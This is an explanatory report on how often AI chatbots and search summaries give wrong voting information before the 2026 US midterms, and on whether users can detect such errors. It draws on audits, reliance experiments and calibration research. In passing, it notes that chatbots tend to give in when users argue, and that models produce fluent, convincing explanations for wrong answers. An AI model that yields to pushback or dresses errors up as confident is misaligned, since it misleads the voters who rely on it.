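# Can users detect errors in AI answers when the stakes are high? Checking, accuracy and voting information

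## What has to happen for a user to catch a wrong AI answer?

An AI answer is a reply that software writes to a person's question, either in a chatbot such as ChatGPT or in a summary above search results, such as Google's AI Overviews. These answers are usually right, but when one is wrong, the user is often the only person who could notice. Two kinds of research are relevant to whether users do notice: audits that measure how often the answers are wrong, and behavioural experiments on what people do with them.

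Most US adults now read AI answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In it, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (when Pew worded the question slightly differently), and 24% said they use them daily. About six in seven chatbot users, or 42% of all adults, use chatbots to search for information. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% are not sure whether they do.

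Fewer people set out to ask a chatbot about politics. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to ask one for "political information", a wider category than how to register or where to vote (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). The summaries reach many more voters because, as *AI and Elections* (States United, 2026) notes, people see them in an ordinary Google search without choosing to open a chatbot.

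### A deadline that comes too late

Arizona counties compare the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with the voter's signature on file. If the two do not match, the voter can "cure" the problem by confirming the signature. For the 2026 elections, the deadline is five calendar days after Election Day. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six AI models on this and other voting questions in English and Spanish. Five of the six gave an outdated deadline of five business days in at least one language. That was the rule for elections with a federal office on the ballot until a temporary law replaced it for 2024 to 2026.

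Suppose a voter in Phoenix learns on Thursday, November 5, 2026, two days after Election Day, that her signature did not match. She asks a chatbot how long she has to fix it, and it says five business days after the election, which is Tuesday the 10th. The correct deadline is five calendar days after the election, Sunday the 8th. Nothing about the answer seems odd to her, so she calls the county on Monday, believing she has a day to spare. Only then does she learn that the county can no longer accept the correction and her ballot will not count.

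PBS reported on a 2024 test in which four of five chatbots said that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before an election, although Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019. A voter who believes this stays home and may never find out that the answer was wrong.

And some wrong deadlines cost nothing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, describes a case in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave registration deadlines in a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Michigan also registers voters in person up to and on Election Day, so someone misled in this way could still have voted. (Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers did part of their testing through a developer connection. The researchers said that they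 had compared those replies with the web version's and found them similar.)

### How a fluent answer comes to be wrong

AI answers are written by a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing which words are likely to follow which. It uses those patterns to build a reply piece by piece. Most chatbots, and the AI Overview, also search the web. The system fetches pages that seem to match the question and passes their text to the model, which writes its reply from those pages and what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

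An outdated rule can enter an answer from the training text, which includes years of pages about past elections, or from the search, which may return a page that an election office never took down. Even the strongest models in the audit did comparatively badly in Arizona, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect a shortage of current pages that are easy to find, more than a failure of any one model. Sometimes a model doesn't search at all. The audit's answers that cited no source probably came from models that had not looked anything up, and only about a third of those answers were complete.

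A model may also be able to give the right rule and still leave it out of an answer. Utah asks mail voters for four identifying digits, but in 2026 a ballot without them still counts if the signature is verified. When asked directly about the digits, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to other questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the fallback. The other five were incomplete. Every statement in them may be true, but they don't tell the voter that a ballot without the digits can still count.

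Little of this shows in the wording of an answer. The audit found that models often replied with certainty where the rule was conditional or had recently changed. More generally, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for plausible output that does not match the facts or the source.) Users who rely on how an answer sounds may therefore miss its errors.

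### From doubt to reliance

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on people using AI advice and argue that researchers have conflated skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source. They distinguish attempting a check from succeeding at one, since a user can look elsewhere and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer determine what one believes or does. In the usual picture, doubt leads to a check, the check exposes the error and the user drops the answer, but this sequence can fail at any step.

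The Phoenix voter never doubted the chatbot's answer. Readers might doubt an answer if it is implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with what they already know. They might also doubt it if they have learned that chatbots tend to get that type of content wrong, such as deadlines or legal provisions. The answer itself would have given the voter little reason for doubt. If she had cured a signature under the old law, it would have matched what she remembered. None of the reviewed experiments compared riskier with safer content in a single design, so nobody has yet shown that knowing which content is risky prompts doubt. In ordinary conversation, people seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, so readers cannot be counted on to doubt an answer on their own.

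Users can also doubt an answer and still not check it. In a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC (2026), only 37% of US adults said it was easy to know whether the information they come across is true. But such general unease doesn't show users which sentence to look up, and people override even specific doubts. In an experiment covered by the review, Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies and logged how 77 participants worked with it. Those who relied on the chatbot most sometimes hesitated over a false statement and accepted it anyway.

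Checking an answer can also fail to reveal an error. If the Phoenix voter had asked a second chatbot, it might well have given her the same wrong date, since five of the six models in the audit did so in one language or the other. A county leaflet from an earlier election would also have shown that date. These matching answers would have made her more confident in the wrong date. Verification works only if the second source is independent of the first one's mistake. For an outdated rule, that means a page revised since the law changed.

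Finally, a user may find the correct date and still act on the chatbot's wrong one, perhaps because the chatbot explained its answer more fully. Users also reject answers without finding anything wrong with them, which protects them from false answers but makes them discard true ones.

Researchers know little about how often each of these steps happens. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning label changes what people end up doing, researchers usually infer the steps in between. The review is about systems that an organisation offers as its own, such as an airline's service bot, rather than chatbots in general, and most of its evidence comes from related settings such as search tasks, quizzes and medical questions.

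### Counting the errors that get through

A simple piece of accounting connects the quality of the answers with the behaviour of the people reading them. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. Let *k* be the share of those wrong answers that the user catches, by reading or by checking. Then

undetected error rate = *e* × (1 − *k*)

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, so *e* is 10%. Readers recognise 10 of the errors immediately because they already know the right answer. Of the other 90 wrong answers, they have some doubt about 30, look up 20, and find the mistake in 15. They have caught 25 of the 100 errors, so *k* is 25% and the undetected error rate is 10% × 0.75, or 7.5%. Of the 75 undetected errors, 60 never raised a doubt. Better sources for the 20 answers that readers looked up could have helped them catch at most five more.

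The share *k* of wrong answers that users catch can differ from the share of all answers that they check. Someone who checks three answers in ten, always the ones that look odd, will have a *k* close to zero if the wrong answers look ordinary. *k* should also count only the errors that users catch while they can still act. The Phoenix voter discovered the error on the Monday, which was too late to help her. *k* may also change when *e* falls, since people may check less once a system has usually been right.

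The value of *e* depends on what counts as wrong. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on an audit commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In the audit, 13.9% of voting answers were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The second figure is closer to a count of possible harm, though neither is more correct.

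The same arithmetic applies to a search engine's list of links, a neighbour or a poll worker, which is a fair point in the chatbots' favour. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots have to be compared with the alternative, because few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search instead, but that AI tools had been getting more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues find that, for the organisation-backed systems in their review, research has not yet shown whether people scrutinise AI answers less than they do ordinary search results.

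### Trusting everything and doubting everything

By the formula alone, a user who disbelieves every answer does best, because they catch every error and the undetected error rate falls to zero. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed from work on radar operators trying to tell aircraft from noise, also counts the right answers a user rejects. In its terms, flagging a wrong answer is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging a right answer is a false alarm. The hit rate is the same quantity as *k*.

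Here are three imaginary users, each with 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong:

| User | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Doubts everything | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
| Tells some of them apart | 70 | 30 | 180 | 3% |

The first two users differ only in bias, their general readiness to call an answer wrong. Neither has any sensitivity, the ability to flag wrong answers more often than right ones. The standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A user who flags 5% of both wrong and right answers scores zero, and so does one who flags 95% of both. The third user in the table, who flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, scores about 1.4.

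Users can also wrongly flag correct answers. They may then waste time looking them up or ignore them, as when a voter dismisses a correct statement that registration closes on Friday. The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A fall in overreliance (relying on wrong answers) does not show that users are closer to that aim. In an experiment with 400 people by Bo, Wan and Anderson, also in the review, three changes to how a chatbot presented its advice each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. On the whole, participants had become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Few researchers score users in a way that directly separates caution from the ability to tell right from wrong answers. In the review's table, only Pak and colleagues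 do, using a hard quiz in which a chatbot mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones.

### What makes a question high-stakes

Here, a question is high-stakes when a wrong answer can cause a large loss, the loss is hard to reverse, and no sign of the error arrives in time to act on it. A wrong closing time for a restaurant meets none of these conditions, because the diner finds the door locked, is mildly annoyed and eats somewhere else. The third condition gets the least attention but accounts for much of the harm. People correct many everyday mistakes without checking anything, because they run into the error while they can still act on it.

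Questions about how, when or where to register or vote often meet all three conditions. A voter who acts on a wrong answer can lose their vote, the election will not be rerun, and the voter commonly learns of the error when a form is rejected or an office is closed. How fully these questions meet the conditions varies by state. Same-day registration gives a Michigan voter a second chance that a voter lacks in a state that closes registration before election day.

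American election law also makes errors more likely and harder to spot. The country has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*, and States United stresses that deadlines, mail-ballot procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct and change between elections. A wrong answer can be correct for a neighboring state, or for the same street two years earlier. In early 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary from August 4 to July 21. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope could not by itself disqualify a mail ballot. Minnesota changed who may witness an absentee ballot in 2024. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues found models giving the old rule for each of these states, and a resident who had voted there for twenty years would have had good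 reason to believe it.

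## How often are AI answers wrong, in ordinary search and on voting questions?

Oumi, an AI start-up, produced the best-known measurement of the accuracy of AI answers in ordinary search when it tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found the Overviews right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google replaced Gemini 2, the model that wrote the Overviews, with Gemini 3.

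### Nine in ten on a trivia benchmark

The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. Each question has one short, fixed answer, such as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The questions are harder than they look, because OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly in a trial.

Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview and turned it into text. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared only the Overview's answer to the question with the reference answer, so errors elsewhere in the Overview did not count. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave the correct age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. If the question was about his age, that Overview counts as correct.

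Some Overviews made errors even when they had found a good source. One linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Another found the right tourism page for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but picked the wrong river from it. Such errors matter for voting because many remedies consist of getting chatbots to read official pages.

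Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported the Overviews. An answer is ungrounded if the cited pages do not fully support it, even if it is true. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how a second model, Oumi's own HallOumi++, compared every claim in 1,609 of the Gemini 3 Overviews with the passages that Google linked to. Of these Overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. More than half of the correct answers were therefore ungrounded.

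News reports also said that the ungrounded share of correct answers had risen from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Webb's figures do show a rise, but they cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable Overviews and citations in both rounds. The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 Overviews, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, the figures are about 42% and 60%. States United wrongly calls Webb's figures error rates in its report on voting questions.

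The support figures are also less certain than the rest of the study. Oumi assumed that Gemini had worked only from the linked passages, page titles and web addresses, but Google may have given it the rest of the page or other pages. A claim that looks unsupported may therefore have had a source that the reader never sees. Oumi, which sells tools for building this kind of checker, verified HallOumi's judgements by hand on only 25 accurate Overviews.

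Google said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. It prefers its own fact-checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three percentage points between the two versions. Even so, three points would be a third of a 9% error rate. The objection about typical searches is stronger. OpenAI selected the questions for difficulty, so the Overviews may well do better than 91% on everyday searches.

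Search Engine Land applied the 9% error rate to Google's five trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure holds only if every search produces an Overview and is as hard as SimpleQA. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with the ordinary list of links. It also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, hallucinates much less than Gemini 3 on another benchmark, so the February error rate may already be too high.

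### The voting audits

Voting questions test AI differently from SimpleQA, because their answers often have several parts and can go out of date between elections.

Several groups tested AI answers before the 2026 midterms. Audits by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Innovating for the Public Good and States United are mentioned above. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on another by Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers about the news. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*.

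| Audit | Date | Questions | Main error figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Three basic questions, six states | 6.9% of Google AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT answers had a factual error |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | A wider set of questions, three states | 0% had a factual error |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Elections, as one of many news topics | Nearly 36% had at least one factual error |
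| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 15 voting questions for each of ten states | 12% outdated or inaccurate in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting-logistics questions taken from popular Google searches | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | A full voter guide for a given address | 22% of guides that named a congressional district named the wrong one |

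The figures in this table don't show that AI answers are worse on voting than on ordinary questions, even though the 12% to 14% error rates in the middle of the table are higher than Oumi's 9%. Oumi tested one Google product on questions chosen for difficulty, while the voting audits tested mostly other products on questions chosen in other ways. None of these studies tested the same systems on ordinary and voting questions of similar difficulty.

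### Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete

De la Fuente and colleagues made the most detailed classification. They asked six models 15 questions for each of ten states, which produced 900 answers in each language. Before reading any of them, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to every question, with the relevant deadlines and exceptions. A language model then flagged possible problems in the replies, and seven analysts decided how to classify each one.

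An answer counted as inaccurate if it contradicted the reference, invented a requirement or presented a conditional outcome as automatic. An outdated answer gave an old date or a superseded rule as current. An incomplete answer was right on the main point but left out something a voter might need to know to avoid having a ballot rejected, missing a deadline or being turned away. Of the answers in English, 71% had none of these faults, about 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete.

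Their summary treats only the inaccurate and outdated answers, 12% in all, as likely to mislead people in a way that affects their vote. But by their own definition, incomplete answers could also prevent someone from voting. Some of these lacked only a useful detail, while others left out the deadline or did not tell a voter without identification about provisional ballots, which officials set aside and count once they have confirmed that the voter was eligible. The share of answers that could lead to a lost vote could therefore be well above 12%, although some of the false statements were about side issues and would not have stopped anyone from voting.

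The audit that Gardner reports on counted 13.9% of answers as containing errors and, separately, 5.9% as consequential. Both figures are interim results from an October sample, not from all of the 151,872 answers the project had collected by then. The group planned a final report with data up to Election Day.

Forum AI's most quoted figure is based on a much broader definition of error. It put more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time." An answer with no false statements could fail that test because of its sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) leads with the same combined figure. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, overstates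 it as chatbots "getting it wrong nearly every time". The share of answers with a factual error, 36%, is closer to what the other audits measured, but it covers election news in general. Questions about candidates, polls and disputes offer many more chances for error than a question about the date of a deadline.

### Which questions go wrong

Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told Schaul and Duncan that chatbots struggle with information that changes quickly, but that where, when and for whom people vote does not change that fast. De la Fuente and colleagues' English results suggest that he is partly right. Outdated rules account for roughly half of the false answers, and the rest were wrong for reasons unrelated to recent changes. For instance, Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3 in two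 responses. Answers from several models suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

The errors also clustered on four of the 150 questions, where between seven and nine of the 12 answers to each were inaccurate or outdated. Three were the Arizona, Pennsylvania and Minnesota questions described earlier, where the law had changed. The fourth was about Ohio voters who have moved and missed the deadline for updating their address. On that question, models simplified a rule with many conditions, sent people to the wrong polling place and overstated what happens to a provisional ballot cast there.

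The share of inaccurate or outdated answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio. In Ohio, the best model gave accurate and complete answers 83% of the time and the worst 30%. In North Carolina, the range was 87% to 27%. Since one model could find and apply the rules, the information must have been available, and the weaker models failed to use it. In Arizona, by contrast, where a shortage of current pages is suspected, no model got above 70%. The researchers picked the ten states partly for recent changes and litigation, and they warn against reading their results as a national average.

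Chatbots did much better with rumours. The same audit included loaded questions that assumed something false or misleading about, say, voting machines or noncitizen voting. The models refuted the claim in 91% of cases in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed it in only 1% and 2%. They did worse on claims that fact-checkers had covered less. On a North Carolina question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots), five of the six models failed to refute the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues cite *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, an August 2026 brief from the Brennan Center for Justice (a policy institute at New York University's law school), as agreeing with them that chatbots seldom endorse false claims. Hendrix (2026) discusses the brief with its co-author Lawrence Norden in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

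Good results on questions about election misinformation are a poor guide to how accurately AI answers questions about voting logistics. Journalists have written thousands of articles about whether the 2020 election was stolen, but far fewer that explain who may witness an absentee ballot in Minnesota.

### No errors in 402 answers

States United's second round stands out because it found no errors in any of the 402 responses. Its researchers asked ChatGPT and Google AI how to register, when the elections were, where to vote, how to vote by mail and who was running, and compared each factual claim with official state websites.

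A sample without errors doesn't mean a true rate of zero. Suppose that the true error rate is *p* and that each answer is an independent draw. The chance that *n* answers in a row are all free of errors is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A system with an error rate (*p*) of about 0.7%, or seven wrong answers in a thousand, would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in a sample of 402 answers. Statisticians use a shortcut for such cases called the "rule of three", which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

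Even the 0.7% limit is too optimistic. In early February, Google AI began replacing its written summaries of election topics with a bare list of links, which had no prose that could be wrong. All 79 responses that the researchers collected from one test account were such lists, as were many from a private browser window. Excluding the 79 raises the limit to about 0.9%. The researchers also asked the same few questions repeatedly, and ten correct answers to one question are weaker evidence of accuracy than correct answers to ten different questions.

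If the error rate had stayed at the first round's 6.9% or 8.2%, getting 402 answers in a row without an error would be practically impossible. But the first round covered three questions in six states, while the second covered more questions in only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. The second round repeated the original three questions, so some real improvement on those is likely. States United also interprets the result as an improvement, but cautions that it may not hold for other questions or states.

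About four months later, de la Fuente and colleagues found plenty of errors in answers about Arizona and Pennsylvania. They also tested other models, but the main reason for the errors is probably the questions they asked. Thousands of pages give the date of Arizona's general election, whereas the deadline for curing a signature is a detail of a temporary law. Correct answers can also go out of date. At the start of the year, Arizona's primary was scheduled for August 4, but by June that date was wrong.

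The chatbot answers that States United tested were also complete less often than they were accurate. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and Google AI did so in 44.4% of its written summaries. Many of these omissions were in answers about Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and others could still file. The answers still counted as accurate because everyone they named was running. Many also didn't mention the state's election website, where a voter could have found the full list.

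### Voter guides and the 48%

In a harder test for the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan asked chatbots for a guide to everything on the ballot at specific addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. To list the right candidates for the House of Representatives, a chatbot has to work out which congressional district the address is in.

ChatGPT named no district in 48% of the guides, and the wrong one in 22% of the rest. Out of every 100 guides, about 41 gave the right district, 11 gave a wrong one and 48 gave none. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) gives both percentages correctly in the text, but the line under the headline reads "A nearly 48-percent error rate." That lumps together two failures with different consequences. A voter whose guide has no House race may notice the gap and look it up, while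 one whose guide lists the neighbouring district's candidates has no such prompt and may compare people who are not on their ballot.

The missing districts also distort any ranking of the chatbots. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually gave no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave districts more often and were wrong for more than one address in five. A chatbot can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, so the rate means little without the share of questions it answered.

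Some guides made mistakes that a well-informed voter would catch. ChatGPT listed a 2026 US Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. Claude listed a Senate contest in Wyoming between two people who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and said that Steny Hoyer, who had announced his retirement in January, was facing a Republican challenger.

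The other audits found similarly large differences between products. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were false or out of date, according to Gardner, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%. OpenAI's models therefore did better than Anthropic's in both audits. Small gaps between models in the June audit mean little, because each model answered each question only once and might have answered differently on a second try, and the models also change every few months.

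### Errors from AI-made websites

Schaul and Duncan traced some of the false districts to their sources. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated an error from a site it cited, MyVoteGA, which had the county in the wrong congressional district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Kevin Cronin, who runs it, was surprised that a chatbot had used it. He told the reporters, "I'm just a guy with a laptop," and corrected the page.

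Another site, the Ballot Brief, was among the sources that the chatbots used most. A former executive of the video platform Rumble runs it and produces most of it with AI tools. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, said that accuracy matters a great deal to him and that the site draws on official government sources. Even if it does, chatbot users get the official information after two AI systems have rewritten it.

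A question asking for a voter guide for an address is probably an easy target for such sites. States publish lookup tools that require voters to enter an address, which leaves little text for a search engine to index. A page headed "Burke County voter guide" matches the question almost word for word. If the page is wrong, the chatbot repeats the error and cites the page as its source.

The sources AI models cite depend on the question. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, which asked mostly about procedure, 60% of citations went to government sites and another 25% to civic non-profits. In States United's test, ChatGPT cited mostly Wikipedia when asked about candidates, typically linking to it five to seven times per answer. Citing more official sources did not make answers more accurate in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, with 95% of its citations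 going to government pages, and Gemini, with 38%. The researchers also saw no sign that anyone had manipulated the models' training data.

False information can reach AI answers in the same way without an AI-made site. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated its survey data. By then, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), its numbers had appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had also picked them up.

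Amazon told The Washington Post that it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can judge them, and Anthropic pointed to its safeguards and testing. Both mentioned new partnerships with Democracy Works, the non-profit that supplies state-specific voting information. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond. After the reporters contacted the companies, ChatGPT and Alexa appeared to handle requests for voter guides differently, so some of these errors may no longer occur.

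### Answers in Spanish

Every model in the June audit did worse in Spanish than in English. Overall, de la Fuente and colleagues found 55% of the Spanish answers accurate and complete, 16 percentage points below the English figure. GPT-5.5 dropped only seven points, to 82%, while DeepSeek dropped to 40% and Muse Spark to 38%.

About two-thirds of the gap came from incomplete answers. Spanish speakers more often got the right basic rule without its deadline or exception, even though the Spanish answers were no shorter. When asked whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave accurate and complete answers 42% of the time in Spanish and 77% of the time in English. Literal translation also caused problems, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. To check that they had judged both languages by the same standard, the analysts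 compared 300 of the answers with the largest differences side by side.

The gap between English and Spanish also varied by state. In Minnesota, accuracy was 77% in English and 50% in Spanish. The size of a state's Spanish-speaking population did not predict how well the models did there. The researchers expect the problem to persist as models improve, because the systems mostly seem to have the information but leave it out of their answers.

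Gardner reports that from September, the project asked four of its questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Of the Spanish answers about voting, 32% were refusals, error messages or blank responses, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, so some readers may not be able to use them. Although a non-answer gives no false information, it leaves Spanish speakers with less help. It can also make Spanish answers look better than they are, because it can't be counted as false.

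### Test conditions and real users

Companies often object that auditors did not test what the public uses. A developer interface, or API, lets programmers send questions to a model quickly and automatically, but it may lack the instructions and election safeguards that a company adds to its app. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through an API, with web search switched on, and list their use of APIs as a limitation. States United used the public versions of ChatGPT and Google AI.

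The objection goes back at least to the test behind the Nevada example. In January 2024, AI Democracy Projects (2024) had election officials and other experts rate the answers of five models. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta, whose Llama 2 was one of the models, called the analysis "meaningless" because it used APIs. Meta said that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would use something else. Proof News, a partner in the project, answered that voters use these models without knowing it, in apps that other companies build on them.

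The companies' objection has some merit, but it explains less than they suggest. Schaul and Duncan found serious errors by asking chatbots for voter guides, and the researchers found that the developer and web versions of Claude gave similar answers about Michigan deadlines. The 2024 figures are now of historical interest, since all five models are obsolete. The experts' ratings cannot be compared directly with the codes that later auditors used, but the fall from about half to between 12% and 14% in the two large audits of 2026 is so big that some of it must be real.

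Other differences between a test and ordinary use would probably make real answers worse, or at least less predictable. The June audit gave each model one neatly worded question with no earlier conversation. Real users ask follow-up questions, mention their own circumstances and sometimes argue, and chatbots tend to give in. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore call their results a best case. Many chatbots also remember past conversations. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on how election answers differ between users. The researchers say it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy. If the differences extend to deadlines and polling places, two neighbours could ask the same chatbot the same question and have different chances of getting a wrong answer.

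## Can people spot a wrong answer by reading it?

A voter who reads an AI answer without checking it elsewhere can judge it only by its wording and what she already knows. In experiments that limited people to these two things, they told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

### Why wrong answers read like right ones

People often judge how much someone knows by how they talk. A neighbour who isn't sure of the registration deadline will probably hesitate or say "some time in October", while one who gives an exact date without pausing has probably looked it up. This works because most people find it hard to be fluent and precise about something they don't know. But Mishra (2026) argues in *Honest Non-Signals* that language models write polished prose whether the content is accurate or nonsense, so the polish is no longer evidence of understanding.

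Length misleads readers in a similar way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when they contained no more information. The paper gives two possible reasons why models explain wrong answers convincingly. One is that companies train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model may settle on an answer before writing the explanation, then produce whatever text best fits that answer.

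Plausibility is a better cue, but a false answer can be plausible too. For a quiz experiment in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had a chatbot make up a wrong answer about who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The chatbot named Giancarlo Fabbroni and described him as a struggling Italian immigrant who worked on the plans in secret and died penniless before the building was finished. The real architect was Julia Morgan, the first woman admitted to the École des Beaux-Arts in Paris. A reader who has heard of neither person has little reason to believe one answer over the other.

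That leaves the reader's own knowledge, which is usually limited on the point in question, because someone who already knew the deadline wouldn't need to ask for it.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with chatbots. About two-thirds of the users had noticed a hallucination. More than half of those said the poor quality of the content gave it away, and a few mentioned intuition or common sense. But a survey like this can only record errors that people noticed. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

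### What models know and what readers think they know

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's own. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The study used three models that are now old. Some participants got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

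The researchers measured how confident the model was in each answer, but participants could not see this. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They then measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the chance of being right. They grouped answers by confidence level and, for each group, compared the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

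calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |confidenceᵢ − accuracyᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. If readers are 90% sure of a group of answers and only 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. The average gap for GPT-3.5's answers was about 29 points, mostly because readers were too confident.

The choice of questions probably explains part of that gap. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader used to more accurate answers would guess too high.

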